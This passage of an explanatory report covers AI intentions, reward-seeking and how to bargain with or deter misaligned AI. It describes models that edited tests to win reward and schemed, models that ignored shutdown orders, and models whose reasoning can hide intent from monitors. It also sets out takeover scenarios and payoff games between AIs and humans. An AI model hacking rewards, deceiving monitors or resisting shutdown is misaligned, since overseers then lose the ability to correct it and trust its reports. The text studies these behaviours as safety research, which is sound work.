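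Training a model to hack made it more sensitive to graders' preferences in general. Redwood Research had trained two models that cheated by editing their tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far the models shifted towards the grader's preference on one choice of coding style. The average shift was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

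This is better evidence of an aim than the fishing trip, because the behaviour changed with what the model believed would be rewarded. It doesn't show whether the model valued reward as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. If graders lost their power over the model, a model that had sought reward only to protect itself would have no reason to keep seeking it.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce them on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but the effect didn't appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the invented documents hadn't worked properly. It might equally mean that reward-seeking depends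 on how a developer trains its models.

### Why training may favour broad motives

A trait can become more common in training even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the equation is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z̄ is the average level of a trait, Δz̄ is how much that average changes in one round of selection, w is the reward, w̄ is the average reward, and Cov(w, z) measures how much the reward and the trait vary together.

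Suppose an AI in training tries many factory plans, and half of them ignore the neighbours. Those plans average 110 units of output and the rest average 90. The covariance between ignoring the neighbours and output is 5, and average output is 100. If training makes each plan more or less common in proportion to its output, the share of plans that ignore the neighbours rises by 5/100, from 50% to 55%. After another round it is about 60%. These plans become more common even though the trainers reward only output.

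*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found this pattern in a small artificial model. A trait that was not part of the reward increased when it was correlated with successful actions and decreased when the correlation was negative. The trait couldn't change if none of the available actions showed it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers remove the cause of a bad trait instead of suppressing the trait afterwards.

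Variety in the training tasks may create one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run can reinforce 1,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one task, a trick that works only on that task could be reinforced all 1,000 times. If they come from 100 tasks that each need a different trick, each trick is reinforced about ten times. But working out what the grader rewards could help with every task, so it could still be reinforced all 1,000 times.

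In the toy model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is diverse enough. The same reasoning applies to any other motive that helps with every task, including a sincere wish to do what users want. If the grader always rewards what users want, both motives earn the same score, so diverse training alone can't separate them.

### Whether a useful motive is more dangerous than malice

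Reward-seeking resembles greed, which Bentham thought was usually more dangerous than anger because it is always present. Seeking reward is useful in every task with a grader, so training may strengthen the motive. Malice towards people doesn't usually help a model finish its work, and in the insecure-code experiments, training on 10,000 ordinary examples removed nearly all of it, even when the cue was present.

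Reward-seeking might be harder to remove. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, so training has nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues expect that safety training may often teach such a model what graders reward without changing its goal, but they didn't test this by trying to train the motive away.

These studies give Bentham some support on how widely and how long a motive operates, but they don't compare how much harm each motive does. Breaking a promise about a software tool is far less harmful than killing a town. A reward-seeking model may also behave very well under a good grader. When the early and late versions of o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise in 9% of runs and the early version in 24%. Telling a malicious model that the grader rewards honesty would not be enough to make it safe, unless it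 also cared about its score.

The two motives may also arise together. In Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to cheat for reward became misaligned in other ways, so training that encourages something like greed may also produce something like malice. Safety training might then remove the hostile answers, which graders can see and mark down, but leave a model that still does whatever it expects will score well.

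## Whether a harmful AI can be bargained with

A harm is negotiable to the extent that an agent would give it up in return for a payment, a concession or a substitute. For example, an AI that does whatever it expects to score well might stop harming people if stopping scored better. How much an agent would have to be offered depends on what it would lose by sparing people.

### The price of sparing the town

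The incidental AI loses 100 − 99 = 1 unit by sparing the town, the instrumental AI loses 100 − 70 = 30, and the terminal AI loses 130 − 100 = 30. Since all three break ties by sparing people, a guaranteed reward equal to the AI's loss would save the town, provided the AI values the reward and believes it will arrive.

The prices change with the circumstances:

| System | Original price | Risk of shutdown falls from 30% to 10% | Clean method makes only 40 units |
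| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidental AI | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Instrumental AI | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Terminal AI | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the risk of shutdown is 10%, the instrumental AI expects 90 units if it spares the town, so the payment needed to make it do so drops to 10 units. The terminal AI's price stays the same because it wasn't under threat of shutdown. If the clean method makes 40 units instead of 99, the incidental AI costs twice as much to buy off as the terminal AI, even though it isn't trying to harm the town.

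At first, the instrumental and terminal AIs would give up the same amount by sparing the town, but they would accept different things in return. The three changes to the town showed that safety from shutdown stops only the instrumental AI, and a better clean method stops only the incidental one. The terminal AI would need 30 units of output or a substitute. If it valued flattening an empty replica of the town at 30 units, people could build one on condition that it left the real town alone. So the intention structure of a harm shows which kind of concession would work, and the concession must be worth at least as much to the agent as what it gives up by sparing people.

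The number of victims also has a different effect on the compensation each of the three AIs would need. If the terminal AI values 1,000 deaths at 30 units and every death counts equally, it would lose 240 million units by sparing eight billion people. The incidental AI's compensation depends on how much output it gives up, which might be the same for a village as for a city. The instrumental AI's compensation depends on how much of a threat people are.

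### What it would cost to leave Earth alone

Much of the dispute over whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone is about how much the AI would lose by sparing people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humanity would gain something by killing people and would have no reason not to. It could burn living things for energy. The sun has far more energy, but the AI could take both, and if it captured all the sun's light, Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and killing them would be easier than policing them forever. In this report's terms, the freezing would be incidental harm, while killing people for fuel or to prevent a rival would be instrumental.

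In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that an AI would lose very little by sparing humanity. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, and that keeping Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano concluded that even a very slight preference about humans would matter more than the resources. An AI that slightly liked people for their own sake would spare them, while one that slightly disliked them might not.

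Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, and he thought the most likely cause was fighting between AI systems. Sparing people would be much riskier for an AI at war, because a delay of a few days could make it lose everything, whereas the same delay would hardly matter to an AI with no competitors.

Soares replied that he had been writing only about complete indifference. He also expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead too quickly for a long war to occur. He thinks an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but that it would then replace us with a version it liked better.

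Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a similar argument in the online resources for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they compare an AI that cares slightly about humans to people who love nature but would happily rid it of parasites. An AI that valued "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might also count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. These examples are good reasons to doubt that slight concern would lead to a good future, but they are weaker evidence that everyone would die, because people survive in several of the page's other examples. Even so, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone."

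For slight concern to save humanity, the AI must also value humanity more than the resources it would give up by sparing it. If sparing Earth took a billionth of the AI's resources and it valued humanity at half that amount, it would kill everyone. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, which is a lot to give up for something the AI barely cares about.

In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated a 50% chance that misaligned AIs would kill more than 99% of people if they took over. He later lowered this to about 20%. He thinks AIs might keep people alive because they are slightly kind, or because aliens or other powerful beings would reward them for it. Some versions of the reward idea involve trading with civilisations that the AI could never contact, which Soares finds confused. Greenblatt added that it would be "totally insane" to depend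 on any of this. Redwood Research also argues that people should make much the same decisions whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%.

### Trading instead of fighting

An AI that gained enough from people would have a reason to spare them even if it didn't care about them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as companies can. Their proposal concerns moderately powerful systems, which might win or lose a war against humanity.

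The argument begins with a game between humans and an AI whose goals differ from its owner's. The owner wants to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI wants to prevent this. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
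| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent and 1,000 instead of 0 against a hostile one. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

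Salib and Goldstein argue that several obvious solutions fail. Threatening to punish the AI adds no deterrence if it already expects its owner to switch it off. A contract not to attack isn't credible, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

A legal right not to be deleted works only with some payoffs. Suppose that under this right, an AI that obeys people gets 1,500 and people keep 3,500. The AI does better than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to share, and no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000.

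Small trades have better prospects. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use on its own goals. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. If each side gains 3 units from every trade, each will have gained 5,001 units after 1,667 trades, more than it could have won by attacking.

That calculation assumes that both sides are patient. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 units, less than the 5,000 it would get by attacking. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has good reason to discount future trades heavily.

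Trade doesn't remove the danger of mutual suspicion. A side that expects an attack still gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting. Salib and Goldstein accept that each side would need to expect the other to cooperate, and think legal rights could help signal cooperation.

They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, researchers let some Israelis trade shares from both sides of the conflict, which made them more likely to vote for peace. These results suggest that trade can promote peace between people, but none of those people could have killed everyone on the other side and taken over their work.

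Trade could restrain even a terminal AI. If the AI earned 3 units from each trade with the town, ten trades would match the 30 units it gains from the deaths. It would therefore spare the town as long as it expected at least ten more trades, and kill once it expected fewer.

### Buying help from an AI that expects to lose

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes bargaining with weaker AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have no more than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Newer models will soon replace an AI like this and may not share its goals, so it might prefer to help people prevent a later takeover if they offered it something in return.

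Such an AI could show that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for using stored records to check whether the AI had kept the deal.

To make a deal worthwhile for an AI, people would have to offer at least as much as it could expect to gain without one. Suppose it has a 1% chance of controlling all future resources and values twice the resources twice as much. A guaranteed 1% share would be just as good. But if it thinks there is only a 40% chance that people will keep their promise, it needs an offer of 2.5%, since 0.4 × 2.5% = 1%. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* calls this kind of increase "trust inflation". An AI with limited wants would accept far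 less. A comment on the Alignment Forum version of *Making deals with early schemers* describes buying off such systems as "super cheap" as a share of all future resources.

Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, have tested a small deal of this kind. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, they gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether it would then stop lying to experimenters. In some versions, objecting also earned up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money made no more difference than an offer to let Claude take its objection directly to Fish.

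The price calculation would predict this result if Claude lied because it objected to the task, since letting it object would address that reason and paying it would add little. The experiment is only weak evidence about more dangerous systems, though, because Claude 3 Opus is an old model that Anthropic trained to be helpful and honest, and it wasn't giving up a chance of power.

### Whether either side would keep its word

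Even if a deal would benefit both sides, they may not trust each other enough to make it. Researchers often deceive AI systems in tests, and they can train false beliefs into a model, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. An AI that receives an offer may reasonably suspect another test. If it believes the offer and admits to being misaligned, its developer may retrain it before keeping the other side of the deal. An AI also can't legally own a bank account, so people could take back any money they gave it.

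One remedy would be never to lie to an AI in messages that carry a particular mark of honesty. Transformer reports that Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed such a policy, which would also compensate AIs that researchers deceive in safety tests. A ban on all deception would interfere with the many tests that depend on the AI believing that a fictional situation is real.

People would have trouble trusting the AI too. They can immediately check a security hole it reports, but they would learn only much later, if at all, whether it had kept a promise never to seize power. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete quickly. It is also unclear whether a promise made in one conversation would bind other copies of the same model. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal so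 that all its copies know about it.

An AI company bargaining with a harmful AI can promise it money or computing power, but the company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future.

### When people have little to offer

The more likely an AI is to win a war, the more it can demand. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than 40%.

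If the AI instead has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 76% from fighting, so people can keep no more than 24% in any deal it would accept. If it were certain to win a war that destroyed nothing, it could expect to get everything, leaving nothing to bargain over. Salib and Goldstein think only an extraordinarily powerful AI could reach that point. It would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything useful and worked too fast for people to destroy their own resources out of spite.

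People might still be useful to an AI that was better than them at everything. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, the AI could gain by leaving them the tasks where its lead was smallest and spending its own time on more valuable ones. For example, people might look after the buildings that house its computers.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned. Suppose a worker produces 3 units of value for the AI, but the energy that keeps the worker alive would be worth 5 units to it. The AI would gain 2 units by taking the energy and letting the worker die. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this is a problem if the AI is short of energy. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that nobody has to trade with people they can coerce or rob.

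Yudkowsky applies this to sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He calculates that Earth's share of the sun's output, which a superintelligence would have to give up, is proportionally as small as $77 is in the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune. Arnault wouldn't send a stranger $77, or pay them $77 for a biscuit he could buy for less elsewhere. This is a better argument against trade than against charity, because many billionaires give away a far larger share of their wealth than that, although not to everyone who asks.

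### Paying for threats

Payments can also encourage the harm they are meant to prevent. Suppose a factory AI makes 99 units with a clean method and could build a dirty plant that would make 97, so it has no reason to pollute. But if the town pays 5 units to any AI that gives up a lethal method, this AI could profit by building the dirty plant and threatening to use it, as long as the plant costs less than 5 units.

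If the town knew the payoffs, it could refuse to pay. The AI would lose 2 units by carrying out its threat, so it would have no reason to do so unless it wanted to frighten other towns into paying. The original incidental AI, by contrast, gains 1 unit by polluting, so it would pollute if the town refused to pay, even though the two demands might look identical from outside.

Transformer gives a similar example. A developer might offer an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it had schemed. The AI could take this as a reason to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later.

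Some AIs would be bad trading partners even if they never made threats. An AI that wanted people to suffer might spend its payment on causing suffering elsewhere. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of an early AI that wants to be a sadistic dictator over digital minds. People might reasonably choose to risk a takeover by a later AI rather than give this one any power.

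### Deterrence without blame

A penalty works much like a payment, but it lowers the AI's score for killing instead of raising its score for sparing. Suppose an outside regulator has a 50% chance of catching an AI that kills. A fine of 2 units would stop the incidental AI, because the expected fine is 1 unit, the same as the payment needed to make it spare its victims. Stopping either of the other two would take a fine of 60 units.

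A regulator wouldn't have to decide whether a harmful AI was guilty in order to deter it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law can deter an AI if the penalty sets back its goals by more than the offence advances them. The AI doesn't need to be conscious. Someone who thinks intentions matter only for prediction can therefore use an AI's intentions to choose a penalty without blaming the AI for them.

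The wrong threat can increase the danger. Suppose the town warns the instrumental AI that it will shut the factory at the first sign of trouble, and this raises the chance of shutdown from 30% to 50%. The AI then expects only 50 units if it spares the town, so the town must offer it 50 units instead of 30. The warning therefore gives the AI a stronger motive to kill the townspeople. To deter this AI, the penalty has to come from someone it can't remove.

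The AI also needs something to lose. If it owns nothing and expects its developer to delete it anyway, a fine won't deter it. Salib and Goldstein argue that property rights would solve this, because an AI that could lose its property would have a reason to obey the law.

The penalty must also reach the right AI, which could be difficult. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who asks an AI to speed up their home internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and brings in several other AI systems. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

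To deal with this, Arbel and colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AIs would run. Each corporation would own the money and computing power its AIs needed, so a fine would set back the goals of whichever AIs controlled it. The AIs would then have a reason to share control only with systems with the same goals. This would make it less important to know which copy did the harm.

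Deals and deterrence both need an AI whose behaviour depends on the incentives it faces. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* requires only that the AI behave better because of the offer and be sensitive to whether people follow through, not that it have consistent goals in every conversation. Some harmful systems wouldn't meet even this standard. The model trained on poisonous recipes gave more harmful answers when a user mentioned a fishing trip, and if that was only a learned association, neither a payment nor a fine would have made a difference.

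An AI can also respond to incentives and still be impossible to buy off. If it preferred killing one more person to any amount of output, no reward or penalty in output would be large enough to deter it, and people would have to contain it or switch it off.

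## Whether intentions in AI systems can be read well enough to predict with

Whether people should offer a harmful AI a payment, threaten it with a penalty or switch it off depends on its goals. The factory examples stated each system's payoffs, but real systems don't come with such a list, which leads to an objection to the prediction-only view. If intention matters only because it helps with prediction, people have to be able to find out what a system's intention is, and knowing it has to improve their predictions beyond what a record of the system's behaviour allows.

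Suppose an AI has run 1,000 factories beside towns that could shut it down, and has killed the residents of 900 of those towns. A forecaster can put the risk to the next such town at 90% without a theory of the AI's motives. If the killings are also the only evidence of those motives, calling the AI murderous won't improve the forecast. But if the next town can't shut the AI down, the record contains no similar case, and the forecaster has to guess which features of the earlier towns mattered to the AI.

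### Intention as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we talk about beliefs and aims in order to make such guesses. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you use its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, you assume that it will work as its designer meant it to, which is how you can know, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, you treat it as an agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. A decent chess player can predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen, though hardly anyone could predict its next move from its code.

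For Dennett, if attributing beliefs and aims to a system reliably predicts its behaviour, then the system has them, and there is no further question about whether it really does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates his idea with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. That description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever is going on in the bear's head.

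This answers part of the objection. An intention can be a hypothesis about the pattern in an AI's record, rather than something hidden behind it. For example, "this AI removes anyone who can switch it off" also makes predictions about hospitals and about towns without off switches. But such a hypothesis is useful only if it predicts better than a more mundane one. For the model trained on poisonous fish recipes, "gives harmful answers when fishing comes up" predicts better than "wants to hurt people".

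### What watching an agent can't settle

Bellot and colleagues work out mathematically how much an observer can learn about an agent by watching it. Their assumptions are generous to the observer:

- The agent acts on a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what.
- It always picks the action that it expects to yield the most utility, and the observer can see how much utility each action yields.
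- In the setting where people have watched it, its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct. The researchers call this being "grounded".

Even then, past behaviour only partly determines what the agent will do in a new setting. The main theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one action there.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which I will call A and B here only for convenience of labelling.

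Forty percent of patients have a certain blood pressure, and among them treatment A helps everyone and treatment B helps half. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone to that blood pressure. Even so, the AI may not choose A for these patients.

But the other 60% of patients have never had that blood pressure, so nobody has seen how either treatment would work on them at that pressure. If the AI believes that A would help none of them and B would help them all, it expects A to help 40% of all patients and B to help 80%. If it believes the reverse, it expects A to help 100% and B to help 20%. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

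In this simple case, the observer can rule out B only if:

p × a − (p × b + 1 − p) > 0

Here p is the share of patients who already had that blood pressure, and a and b are the shares of those patients whom A and B help, respectively. The left side is A's worst possible result minus B's best possible result. With the numbers above, it is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. If 80% of patients had already had that blood pressure, it would be 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.2, and the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose B. So the observer can learn more from the record when the new situation resembles the old one.

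Watching the agent in several settings also narrows the possibilities. But if the agent learns that something has changed, and nobody knows what the change is, its past behaviour rules out nothing. The same is true if the observer has no idea how the agent's real goal relates to the utility that people are measuring. Someone who has seen a factory AI make 100 units and kill a town, and doesn't know which of the three systems it is, is in roughly that position.

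Foresight is also hard to read from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues define harm as leaving someone worse off than another choice would have. Suppose an AI picks a drug that cures 60% of patients over one that cures 50%. It may believe that everyone the old drug would have cured will also recover on the new one, and so expect to harm nobody. Or it may believe that the 40% the new drug fails would all have recovered on the old one. It makes the same choice either way, so the choice can't show whether it knowingly harmed anyone.

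These are limits on what an observer can guarantee. A forecaster might reasonably consider some of the possible beliefs far-fetched and give them little weight. Engineers can also change the situation a model faces. In the blackmail experiment, researchers removed the models' apparent motives and learned something they would not have learned by repeating the original scenario, however many times.

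### Lessons from ape language

Experiments can also mislead if researchers are too ready to see intentions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", or covertly pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many researchers thought that apes were close to mastering language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

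Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think scheming research has made similar mistakes. They criticize it for too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories, and language about beliefs and desires that the results don't justify. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. But the researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

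They make a similar complaint about a study of models that cheated at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of its games, and they accept that this was hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly.

Their most useful suggestion is to repeat an alarming experiment with a harmless scenario. Some models have ignored an order to shut down when they also had an order to finish a set of maths problems. If a model wavers just as much when told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, the shutdown result may show only that models handle conflicting instructions badly. It would then be a mistake to predict from that result that they will try to stay switched on.

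Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly doesn't necessarily want to hurt anyone, and the role doesn't predict what the actor will do at home. But this is a weaker reason to avoid talking about aims than it seems, because if a model plays the same helpful assistant all day, people mostly need to predict the assistant. The role can change, however. Some of the models trained on insecure code seemed harmless until they received a question in a code template, so a forecaster would need to know what makes a model switch characters as well as what each character wants.

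This criticism applies less to some later experiments. The replays of the July 2026 cybertesting incident and the reward-seeking experiment on o3 each tested a particular explanation of the behaviour instead of collecting striking examples of it.

### Whether the failures are consistent

Ascribing an aim to an AI is useful only if its behaviour is consistent enough to fit one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how consistent models' errors are. They run a model on the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

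error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of the total error. Three faulty heating systems that are all meant to keep a room at 20°C show how it works:

| Room temperature | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 23°C | 9 | 0 | 0% |
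| 17°C or 23°C, equally often | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 21°C or 25°C, equally often | 9 | 4 | 31% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples for each question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. This wasn't only because hard questions take longer. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half, the longer half was more inconsistent, although about equally accurate. (Another possible explanation is that a long argument can end plausibly at more answers than a short one can.)

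Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this conclusion doesn't follow. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model that rarely errs can still score near 100%, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores zero. So a very capable AI with a high score might still pursue a goal effectively. In a reply to the post, the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

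The score also depends on which result the researchers measure. For example, a terminal AI might use a different poison in each simulation run but always kill the same number of people. And consistency doesn't prove an aim, because an AI whose map wrongly shows the town as empty would kill everyone every time. RobertM similarly notes that when small models consistently fail a task because they aren't capable of it, that doesn't show they want to fail.

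The measure still helps in choosing how to predict a model's behavior. If a model deletes the wrong file in 3% of runs, and a different file each time, planning for a 3% failure rate is better than looking for a motive. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to matter more when developers reward the wrong thing, and the results for o3 fit this. Late in training, whether o3 broke its promise depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded, so knowing its aim would predict its behavior much better than knowing its average failure rate.

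### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. When a model's intention isn't clear from its behaviour, the chain of thought is the most obvious place to look. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to separate planned harm from mistakes by AI agents that operate a computer for a user.

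In the main example, a user asks an agent to set up an account with limited access to a server. The agent turns on password login for the whole system, which makes the server easier to break into. The researchers' tool looks for failures like this by making small changes to harmless requests, running them, and revising them based on what the agent does. Starting from requests about operating systems, it got harmful behaviour out of Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of cases. This figure shows how easily a determined search can find such failures, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet one.

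Jones and colleagues call these behaviours "unintended" because the user didn't intend them, but they count only behaviour that the agent undertook deliberately. They exclude mistakes, such as clicking Delete instead of Save after reasoning that the user wants to keep a file, but include changing everyone's login settings if the agent planned to do so in its reasoning.

This test identifies planned acts better than planned harms. The agent in the server example changed the settings on purpose because it misread the request as requiring the change. Its plan would have worked equally well with a change that left the server just as safe, so the change was a means to the agent's goal, while the security risk was a side effect. Someone would have to check whether the agent's reasoning mentioned the risk to find out whether it foresaw it, and the agent could have foreseen the risk without mentioning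 it.

The researchers themselves call written reasoning an imperfect proxy. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can fail to reflect how a model reached its answer, each of which needs a different test:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
| --- | --- |
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification afterwards | Give it a hint that changes its answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint |
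| The model needs to write something in order to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove the reasoning, and see whether performance drops as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and see whether performance drops |

Evidence from 2026 suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to intentions in at least some leading models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can do many more tasks than earlier OpenAI models without writing any reasoning, and it is better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to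 monitor than its past models, though Argon's reasoning was still readable and informative.

OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also says Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In simulated hacking challenges, however, Astra attempted forbidden attacks more often than Sol, though perhaps only because it thought the targets were fake.

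A model that can control its reasoning isn't necessarily hiding its intentions, but its reassuring statements are weaker evidence than those of a model that can't. This applies to Astra's main stated reason for holding back in those challenges, which was that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. A model's admission that it plans to do harm is usually more informative, since it has little to gain by inventing such a plan, except perhaps when it is playing a part. Developers can also make the problem worse by penalising a model for what it writes. Davies and Bearman warn that this may teach the model to conceal bad intentions without changing its behaviour.

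Developers can test whether an agent's reasoning adds anything to a record of its behaviour by giving one monitor only the agent's actions and another both the actions and the reasoning, then comparing how much bad behaviour each catches. Davies and Bearman call the difference "uplift" and want developers to publish it regularly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported such comparisons, but they used different tasks and measures, so one company's models can't easily be compared with another's. Jones and colleagues cite earlier evidence that access to the reasoning does help. If the uplift fell to zero, the objection to reading intentions this way would be right, at least for the kinds of behaviour tested.

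### How the law can manage without AI intentions

Courts can't wait until AI intentions can be read reliably, and the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts don't need to read them. Current AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, so if liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by leaving the harmful act to a program. Ayres and Balkin would use objective standards instead. The law could presume that an AI intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or could ask whether its conduct met a standard of reasonable care. Under either standard, the people who design, deploy and use the system are responsible.

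This resembles Holmes's habit of judging a killer by what a prudent man would have foreseen. It would treat the three factory AIs alike, since anyone could foresee that the smoke or the poison would kill the townspeople. That may be fine for deciding who is liable, and Barbara Wootton would probably have approved of leaving out motives. But a court that stopped there would not learn which change would prevent the next killing.

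Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would have courts look more closely at the system. They propose three observable features as stand-ins for the usual legal concepts:

- how far the system directs its behaviour towards a goal, as a proxy for intent
- how it predicts the effects of what it does, as a proxy for foresight
- what safeguards it has, as a proxy for the standard of care.

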